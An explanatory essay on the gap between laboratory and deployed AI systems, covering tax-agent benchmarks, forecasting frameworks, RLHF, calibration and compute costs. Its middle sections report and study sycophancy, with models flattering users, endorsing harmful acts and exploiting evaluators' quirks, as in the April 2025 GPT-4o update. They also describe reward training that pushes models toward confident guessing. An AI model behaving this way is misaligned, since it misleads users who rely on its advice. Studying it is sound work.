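# From laboratory AI to deployed AI: how products differ from the systems first demonstrated, and what that does to forecasts

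## What separates a laboratory result from a product in use?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system usually changes between its first demonstration and its everyday use. The laboratory version is the one its developer first demonstrates or tests, often with more computing power, fewer limits and selected tasks. The deployed version is the one that customers or the public can use. It has a price, usage limits, standing instructions and safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that a company adds to prevent misuse or unsafe action. A company may also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment.

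The deployment gap is the difference in performance between a system's laboratory version and its deployed version in real use. The deployment lag is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide use. Both matter for forecasts because most forecasting methods aim to predict the date of the first demonstration, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Employers and labour ministries mostly need a later date, when many people use the deployed version and their work changes.

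### A tax agent, from first test to statistics

Imagine an AI agent that prepares and files a company's annual tax return. An agent is a language model that can act through software, for instance by searching, opening documents and filling in forms. Researchers test similar agents and several companies sell them, so real figures exist for much of the path from laboratory to product.

The path starts with a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its purpose is to compare AI systems. For company tax the nearest one is Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, from a company that evaluates AI models. It has 193 private questions, mostly on US corporate tax. Tax professionals wrote a list of checks for each question, about 24 on average, and marked roughly 40% of the checks as ones that a correct answer cannot omit. A language model does the grading, by this formula:

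task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

The rubric score is the weighted share of checks that an answer satisfies, and it drops to zero if the answer fails any compulsory check. Citation quality is the share of cited sources that are real and authoritative. In September 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 77.64%. On a stricter measure that Vals AI also reports, the share of questions on which an answer satisfied every check, it scored 49.22%. The same system can therefore be accurately described as scoring 78% on corporate tax research or as getting it fully right less than half the time. The test consists of written questions, so neither figure measures the ability to file a return.

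A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model in a test or product that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a Columbia University benchmark for individual US tax returns, gives the agent part of a taxpayer's facts, an empty workbook, tools for editing it and a fixed collection of guidance from the US tax authority. The agent has 30 minutes and must get the remaining facts from a simulated taxpayer who answers only the specific question asked. Giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the guidance raised the share of returns on which it got every key field right by 7.3 percentage points. A vendor who builds a different harness around the same model should expect a different result, possibly a better one.

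Post-training is training after the first large-scale training on text, and it shapes how a model answers and acts. Inference compute is the computing a model uses each time someone uses it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes an increasing share of recent progress to techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model spend more computing on intermediate steps before it answers. If a developer repeats post-training before release, or a vendor caps inference compute to save money, customers get a different system from the one originally tested.

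Cost matters once somebody turns the tested agent into a product. Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $13.18 and took 29 minutes for each question on the Vals AI test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 71.93%, less than six points lower, for about $0.32 and in 8 minutes. Costing a fortieth as much is a large advantage in a high-volume service. But under the stricter rule, which is nearer to what a client with a tax bill cares about, the gap widens to more than twelve points, with Muse Spark at 36.79% and Claude Fable at 49.22%. A tax firm might well pay the $13, which is small beside an accountant's fee, but the provider of a free chatbot probably could not afford it.

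The product may also do a different job from the one in the test. The start-up Byron supports the main US business returns, for partnerships and for two kinds of corporation. Accounting Today's *Byron launches with AI for business tax workflows* reports that an accountant starts every engagement, defines the agents' tasks, and keeps the final judgment and the accountability. A competing product, TaxGPT, prepares the return without a person operating it and passes it to a second agent for review. The accountant must still settle the flagged items and submit the return, according to Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return*. TaxGPT handles individual returns, and the International Accounting Bulletin lists company returns as planned. These firms sell an agent together with a licensed professional. If the pair does better than the agent alone did in the laboratory,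 as it may, the deployment gap is negative, but every hour of checking reduces the saving.

Accountants check an AI system's work because it may not be reliable. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average, and an average score gives a firm little idea of which return will go wrong. Vals AI published one of its test questions, about how New York and California treat a tax credit for business partners. Claude Opus 5 came second on the whole test with 75.06%, but it scored zero on this question because it failed a single compulsory check. Eleven of the other seventeen models also scored zero.

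Small error rates also add up over a long document. The vendor Magnetic claims that 99.9% of the fields its agent fills in on common forms are correct, according to Accounting Today's *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee*. If a return had 200 fields and errors struck them independently, the chance of an error-free return would be 0.999^200, or about 82%. Real errors cluster, so the true chance could well be higher. DAPLab found that stronger models concentrate their remaining mistakes in a few tax issues. Even so, the best score in its tests was 91.9% for key fields, and the best score for returns with every key field right was 64.0%. Those results come from 55 synthetic cases, and the paper is still under review.

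Magnetic waives its fee for any return with an error that changes the tax due by $10 or more. It says 3% of users claimed the waiver in the spring 2026 season, but that figure leaves out errors that customers did not notice.

Scores like these go out of date quickly. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (2025) found that the best models correctly calculated fewer than a third of its simplified federal returns, and that test covered only the final arithmetic, after somebody had collected and entered the data. By September 2026, Vals AI had stopped running its older *TaxEval* test on new models because performance had saturated, with a top score of about 80%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses "deployment gap" more narrowly, to mean the difference between benchmark scores and reliability in production. It argues that high scores on saturated tests increasingly reflect the easy and middling tasks,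 which least resemble difficult work in a real company. The category scores in Tax Agent Bench fit that argument fairly well. The best score was 87.97% for calculations and 73.18% for forms and filings, the category closest to the imagined agent's job.

One popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The evaluation organisation METR estimated a 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and newer models have passed that. If the tax agent had a five-hour horizon at 50%, it would spoil about half of the returns that take an accountant five hours. A firm would want a far higher success rate, and the horizon at that rate is shorter.

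If the product is good enough and a few firms buy it, they still have to connect it to their tax software, decide who reviews its work and explain it to clients. Clients may be unwilling to trust it. *AI loses ground to pros as taxpayers rethink who should do* (The Tax Adviser, 2026) reports that in a survey for the company Invoice Home, 37% of respondents in 2026 said they would consider trusting AI over hiring a tax professional, down from 43% a year earlier. This is one company-sponsored survey about taxpayers' own returns, but it shows that willingness can fall while the models get better.

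The last step is an effect visible in statistics, such as fewer working hours per tax return, lower fees or a change in the number of tax preparers. A few enthusiastic firms cannot produce such an effect. For generative AI as a whole, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports in his slides *AI as Normal Technology* that about 40% of US adults were using it, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He translates this into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

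### Two ways of dividing the path

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed three stages: invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Diffusion is the social process through which use of the technology spreads, and it can require changes to firms, norms and laws if the technology is disruptive enough. They use "adoption" to mean a single decision by a person, team or firm to use the technology. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) splits diffusion into two stages, making four in total. Users first learn to work with the product, and organisations and institutions then adapt around it.

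Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability existence comes when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability, before broad effects appear. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. Language models drafted most of the paper's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

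The table shows both schemes alongside the tax agent. The last column comes from Narayanan's slides. An uplift study measures how much better or faster people work with a tool than without it.

| Event | Narayanan and Kapoor | Sarma and colleagues | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's agent completes test returns | Invention of the model, and the start of innovation | Capability existence | Benchmarks |
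| A vendor sells the agent at a price | Innovation | No new stage until use is wide | Uplift studies |
| Accounting firms begin to use it | Diffusion: early adoption | Operational deployment, once use is wide | Surveys |
| Firms reorganise, and hours or fees change | Diffusion: adaptation | Onset of transformation, if the scale is large | Economic indicators |

The two frameworks define their first stages differently. Narayanan and Kapoor start with invention, the development of a method, and the method behind the tax agent is years old. RAND starts with capability existence, when a system first has a particular ability, which may happen only after somebody has built a good harness around an existing model. RAND's first stage can therefore occur during what Narayanan and Kapoor call innovation.

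They also treat a product launch differently. For Narayanan and Kapoor, an AI tax agent with ten customers is a finished innovation, but on RAND's definition it has not reached operational deployment, because few people use it. When a developer adds a capability to a product that hundreds of millions of people already have, RAND's second stage, read literally, begins on the day of release. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the capability has hardly spread by that day. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

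The last stage of the invention-to-diffusion scheme is a process of growing use, while RAND's last stage is reached when a system's effects pass a threshold. Some effects do not need many users. A small group could affect national security with a system that is very good at breaking into computers, so Sarma and colleagues advise that safety and security measures should follow capability, while labour and education policy can track economic change. RAND's stages are easier to date, but the invention-to-diffusion scheme is more useful for explaining a delay because each of its stages has its own obstacles.

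### Why "when will AI do it?" has several answers

Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They give the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". The researcher is predicting when such a system will first exist, and the economist is predicting when it will have a major effect on jobs, so both could be right if the effect comes at least fifteen years after the system. They may still disagree, because the researcher might expect the effect by 2032 and the economist might doubt that the system will exist before 2040. Asking each of them to predict both dates would show whether they disagree.

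Whether AI does company tax returns yet also depends on what counts as doing them. It already does them if it is enough for an agent to do much of the preparation under an accountant's direction. But the test results above suggest that agents don't yet get everything right with nobody checking. We can't use any benchmark to date a visible change in the number of tax preparers.

AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which shows that wording alone can move an answer by decades. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Forecasters differ, for example, on how long AI will take to get from the laboratory into widespread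 use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, while the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, reject the claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse. The RAND review warns against assuming that AI will take as long to deploy as earlier technologies did, because software spreads almost instantly and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment.

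These dates reflect two separate problems. First, the product performs differently from the laboratory version, for example because it runs on a cheaper model or handles messier documents. Second, people take time to adopt even a good product. If a tax agent matched its best laboratory score on every client's return, accountants and their clients would still have to be persuaded to use it, and because returns are annual, they could fully test it only once a year.

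Low use is therefore weak evidence that a product lacks capability. The "thinking" models were already capable, but almost nobody used them in the year after they became available. Narayanan and Kapoor report that their use rose dramatically once the product design changed and GPT-5 began switching between models automatically.

The two problems can also make each other worse. If the deployed version falls short of what customers need, they wait for a later one, which delays adoption. If few customers use it, the vendor sees few of its mistakes on real work. Magnetic says it set the threshold for its guarantee as low as $10 partly to give accounting firms an incentive to report every error they find.

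## How does user feedback change a model?

When an AI tax agent gets a figure wrong, its customer can report an error that somebody else can check. Most feedback on a chatbot is vaguer, such as clicking a thumbs-up, choosing which of two answers they prefer, or coming back the next day. The developer uses this feedback to decide how the next version should behave. People usually like the resulting product better than the laboratory version, but it can also be less accurate or express more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

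### From comparisons to a trained model

After its first large-scale training, a language model is called a base model. It is good at continuing text but not especially good at doing what somebody asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of turning it into an assistant. The standard description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022). They used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

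OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts at this stage produced many judgements that one answer was better than another.

The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The scores have to predict people's choices by this rule:

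P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 95% if A is three points ahead. For each pair, the reward model's penalty is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is about 0.05 if P was 95% and about 3 if P was 5%. A high score means that people would probably choose the answer over others, which they may do even if it is false.

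In the last stage the language model writes answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For each answer it tries to maximise

r − β × log(P_new / P_start)

P_new is the probability the model now gives the answer, and P_start is the probability it gave before this stage began. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty lowers its score by about 2.3β. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because the reward model approximates human judgement imperfectly, and with enough training a language model will start to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

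The human judgements are noisy too. Pairs of contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted the choices of contractors outside its training group with 69.6% accuracy. The training preferences also did not quite match the developer's main priorities, because the researchers prioritised helpfulness to the user when they collected training data but asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

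Later methods simplify the procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a judgement of whether a single answer is desirable, as *InstructionCP* (2024) explains. A live user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a judgement of this kind.

### How live users enter the process

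OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains a base model to imitate good answers, then applies reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can supply the last signal, in which case they directly change what the model learns.

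In a later A/B test, the company gives a finished candidate to a small number of users and compares ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns with those for the existing model. The results help the company decide whether to release the candidate to everyone else, but the test does not change the model itself. If approval both shaped the training and decides the test, a model that has learned to please people will tend to pass. Public rankings based on users' votes, which some developers tune their models to win, have the same weakness.

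A small invented example shows how approval can outweigh correctness. A blunt, correct answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.3 for approval. A flattering, wrong answer scores 0 for correctness and 0.9 for approval. The developer puts weight w on approval and 1 − w on correctness, which gives these totals:

blunt answer: (1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.3 = 1 − 0.7w

flattering answer: (1 − w) × 0 + w × 0.9 = 0.9w

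The totals are equal when 1 = 1.6w, so the wrong answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.625. More generally, the threshold is the correct answer's lead on correctness divided by the sum of that lead and the flattering answer's lead on approval, here 1 / (1 + 0.6). A developer can raise the threshold by training the model to give correct answers more politely. If the correct answer earned 0.6 for approval, the wrong one would score higher only when w exceeded 0.77. The threshold falls when errors are hard to detect. If the grader marked the wrong answer correct 40% of the time, that answer would average 0.4 for correctness and the threshold would fall to 0.5. This is one reason to expect more flattery in personal advice than in arithmetic, where errors are easier to detect.

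The drift penalty makes the change gradual, though it can still be large. Under the objective above, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of one answer against another by e^(score difference / β). Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either of the two answers. After training, it gives the flattering answer about 12% of the time if w is 0.5 and about 77% of the time if w is 0.7. Real systems have many more signals and possible answers, but a modest change in weights can have the same kind of effect.

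### GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to it since May 2024, so a benchmark score from its launch did not apply to the model people were using a year later. The company began releasing another update on 24 April and finished the next day.

The new version flattered people. OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit its evaluators' quirks to make answers look better without improving them.

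OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May described several changes made together, meant to improve the use of feedback, memory and fresh data, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the example above, that amounts to raising w.

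OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no weights or measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the ratings. The company said memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The update had gone through the usual checks. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but in this case the risk was to the user. In the A/B test, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it.

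Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later said that this was the wrong call.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong with the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was the fastest remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a very large number of people used the faulty version within a few days. The rollback presumably also removed any real improvements the update contained.

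OpenAI promised to treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and announce small changes publicly. These measures are sensible, but they add work between finishing a model and releasing it.

### Does training for warmth cost accuracy?

The GPT-4o update combined too many changes for anyone to isolate a cause. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested one of them, a friendlier style, in a controlled experiment. They took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply more warmly, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two Llama models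 from Meta, one from Mistral and one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

The researchers tested each original model and its warm copy on the same questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. The warm copies had higher error rates on all four tasks, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% in relative terms.

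The gap changed when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model, or a wrong answer they believed.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

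The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which applies to particular models and emotionally loaded conversations. The average for plain questions is well below that range and is the better guide to ordinary factual queries.

Several checks support the claim that warmth caused the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, neutral rewrites of the same replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking a model to be warm through its system prompt, without extra training, produced similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

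Four of the five warm models also did about as well as the originals on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. The fifth, the smallest Llama model, scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. All five had become less accurate in conversation, but a developer who looked only at those tests would have seen little sign of this in four of them.

The experiment did not use ratings from real users, so it shows the harm a warmer style can do, but not that feedback always produces such a style. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining emotion, personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare. The five models were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. I expect the exact figures to change with newer models, but the conflict to remain wherever people prefer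 agreement to correction.

### Flattery in deployed chatbots

Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 deployed models in a study that *Science* published in March 2026. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study, reports that human respondents endorsed the user's conduct in 39% of cases and the models endorsed it much more often. In about 2,000 further cases, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, most commenters had decided against the person asking, but the models took that person's side 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of harmful or illegal acts.

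Press reports differ on how much more often the models endorsed users' actions than humans did. English-language coverage gave the gap as "49% more often", which would put the models' rate at about 58%. Lee argues that the gap is 49 percentage points, which would put the rate at about 88%. His reading fits the other reported figures better, since the most agreeable model scored 94%, 55 points above the human rate of 39%.

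One test case described a person who found no bin in a park and tied a bag of rubbish to a tree. Most people criticised this, while GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up, according to 24 Chasa's *Проучване*, a Bulgarian report on an earlier version of the study. The researchers also had volunteers discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering chatbot or one altered not to agree automatically. Those who used the flattering one became surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile. In the published version, with 2,405 participants, one exploratory measure of apologies and admissions of fault fell from 75% to 50%.

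The participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that judges chatbots by ratings and return visits would therefore favor the flattering one, even though it gave worse advice. The experiment is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o episode that approval can conflict with good advice, because the researchers controlled which chatbot people used.

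Newer products may be less sycophantic. In September 2026, a journalist ran five informal tests on ChatGPT for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. When she wrote that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT agreed only in part. When she wrote the opposite in a fresh conversation, it replied "Broadly, yes" and added qualifications. It also challenged her claim that AI writing is easy to recognise, even after she mentioned her 15 years as a technology journalist. Five tests are too few to show how often ChatGPT is sycophantic, and the users she quotes disagree about whether the problem has gone away.

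### What feedback adds

Most people would find a language model hard to use if it had not been trained on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with answers from an InstructGPT model that had 1.3 billion. The contractors preferred the smaller model's answers, although it was less than a hundredth of the size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions. Other contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences.

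On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time versus 41%). So feedback can reduce errors when the people giving it can see them. A contractor with the source text can check a summary against it, but someone asking for medical or personal advice often can't check the answer.

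The same training lowered some benchmark scores, including those for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original text training. Anyone who judged the early RLHF versions only by those benchmarks would have thought them worse than their predecessors, although the people giving them instructions thought they were better.

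OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) suggests that this training mostly changes how a model uses the abilities it already has. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base version of GPT-4 and the version after RLHF did equally well on average. When people compared whole systems on 5,214 prompts from users, they preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. If preference training makes a base model's abilities available to people who can't write clever prompts, it narrows the deployment gap.

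### Why confidence becomes less informative

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. In a product, calibration can matter as much as a few points of accuracy. An accountant using a well-calibrated AI tax agent could concentrate on the entries with low confidence, but she would have to check every entry if the agent were equally confident about all of them.

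The GPT-4 report is the usual historical reference for how post-training can damage a model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction training and RLHF worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. The same paper attributes the problem to how most benchmarks score answers. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so developers who train for the score will get a model that guesses.

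*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. Base models learn to predict text under a loss function that penalises misplaced confidence. A model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence, and training tends to find easy improvements like this. Training for reward has no such effect. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%, a model that gives them in those proportions is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time and earns more reward, but someone who asks repeatedly will get the same answer every time and may take it for certain.

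The researchers tested this in more than 650 evaluations across several families of models. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family of three models, the base version and the version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than the version trained on preferences with DPO.

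*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning increases overconfidence even when models are trained on problems with checkable answers rather than on human approval. Its base models were already badly calibrated on mathematics, with confidence and accuracy differing by more than 30 percentage points on average. Nakkiran and colleagues also found poor calibration on mathematics when base models reasoned step by step, although theirs were underconfident.

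Developers can repair much of the damage to calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on correct examples, including examples of judging its own answers. Its average calibration error was then 3.4 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a copy that received more reinforcement learning on the same data. A company that buys access to a model can sometimes correct the confidence scores itself. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini reported complete certainty on 45.7% of questions in a broad multiple-choice test, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. After a statistical correction, the average calibration error was below 5% on most benchmarks.

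Calibration can also improve from one model generation to the next. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on medical exam questions where its confidence was about 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. Forecasters shouldn't assume that calibration lost in deployment is lost permanently, because developers can fix it if they measure it and customers care about it.

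### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models that ChatGPT users could choose. Many users objected publicly. Some relied on GPT-4o for their work, and others missed its manner or felt that they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In April the company relied on favourable ratings to release a model, which it then withdrew. In August it withdrew an older model that it considered outdated, but customers made it reverse the decision. They were not asking for the sycophantic April update, which had been withdrawn more than three months earlier. Users may have preferred the older model out of habit, or because they liked its tone or were used to its results, but public complaints don't show which of these reasons mattered most or how many users shared them.

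The attachment was not surprising. OpenAI had written in May that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. The Indian Express' *Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend* cites a September 2026 survey in which 27% of US adults used chatbots for personal, emotional or social questions, and nearly a third of those users regarded their main chatbot as a friend. People this attached to a chatbot may not want a replacement, even one with better test scores. For subscribers who went back to GPT-4o, the launch of GPT-5 changed the model they used only temporarily.

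## How do cost and competition decide which version is sold?

OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within days because it had already been running the model for millions of people. Many laboratory systems never reach that scale. A developer can spend thousands of dollars on a single answer to set a record, but few customers would pay that much, so the developer usually sells a cheaper system. Competition also leads developers to cut prices and release models early, and sometimes to build a special version for a public ranking.

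### o3 before and after its release

In December 2024 OpenAI showed a preview of o3, a reasoning model. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored only 5% on these puzzles.

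ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two runs of a preview of o3 on 100 private puzzles. With six attempts per puzzle, the preview scored 75.7% at an estimated $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it used about 172 times as much computing and scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,560 a puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle ARC Prize had paid people. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles than the smaller one for an extra $453,000, or about $38,000 per additional solution.

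These dollar figures are rough because OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize estimated them from other models' prices. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a first estimate of $6,677 for the smaller run on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize later switched to the price of o1-pro and then to the price of o3-pro, which is $80 per million tokens (short pieces of text). The current table still gives $66,772 for those 400 puzzles. At $80 per million, the 111 million tokens used would cost about $8,900, so that entry probably still uses the o1-pro price.

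The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because it tended to finish the easier puzzles first. Counting the missing answers as failures would lower the score to about 30%, below the score at the low setting.

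OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. It had less computing available for each answer, was tuned for chat and other products, and accepted images, which the preview did not. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but did not directly train the released model on them. With so many changes, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop in score came from saving money. Some of it may have come from less training on these puzzles, which most customers would never notice.

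The drop was also temporary. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, had scored 87.5% in August, the same score as the preview's most expensive run 20 months earlier.

Sometimes the commercial version performs better than the one in an official test. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports results on a newer ARC Prize benchmark of unfamiliar computer games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history once that grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but developers who buy the model can use both settings.

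### Why computing power creates two versions of a capability

A simple way to use extra inference compute to improve accuracy is to take a majority vote over many attempts. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its errors on different attempts are independent. The majority answer is then right about 68% of the time with 5 attempts, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. A company could therefore demonstrate the model at 98% accuracy using 101 attempts, then sell the same model at 60% accuracy using one. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, the majority answer from 101 attempts is right only about 2% of the time.

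Real attempts are not independent, and o3 may have used its computing in a more sophisticated way. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps with another model judging them. But the returns diminished similarly, with 172 times the computing adding about 12 points.

Developers now routinely sell models at several points on this curve. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes three versions offered in July 2026: a flagship called Sol, a balanced model called Terra and a low-cost model called Luna. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave them 59, 55 and 51 points on its index of overall performance. Its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that Terra cost about 50% less per task than Sol, and Luna about 80% less.

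The range across the whole market is much wider. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, puts the average cost of a basic run at $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a GLM model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is a 154-fold difference, though the GLM figure is an upper bound because the provider's records don't show whether discounts applied. A forecast that "AI" will be able to do a data task by some date could refer to either model.

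### Systems that companies kept, withdrew or rationed

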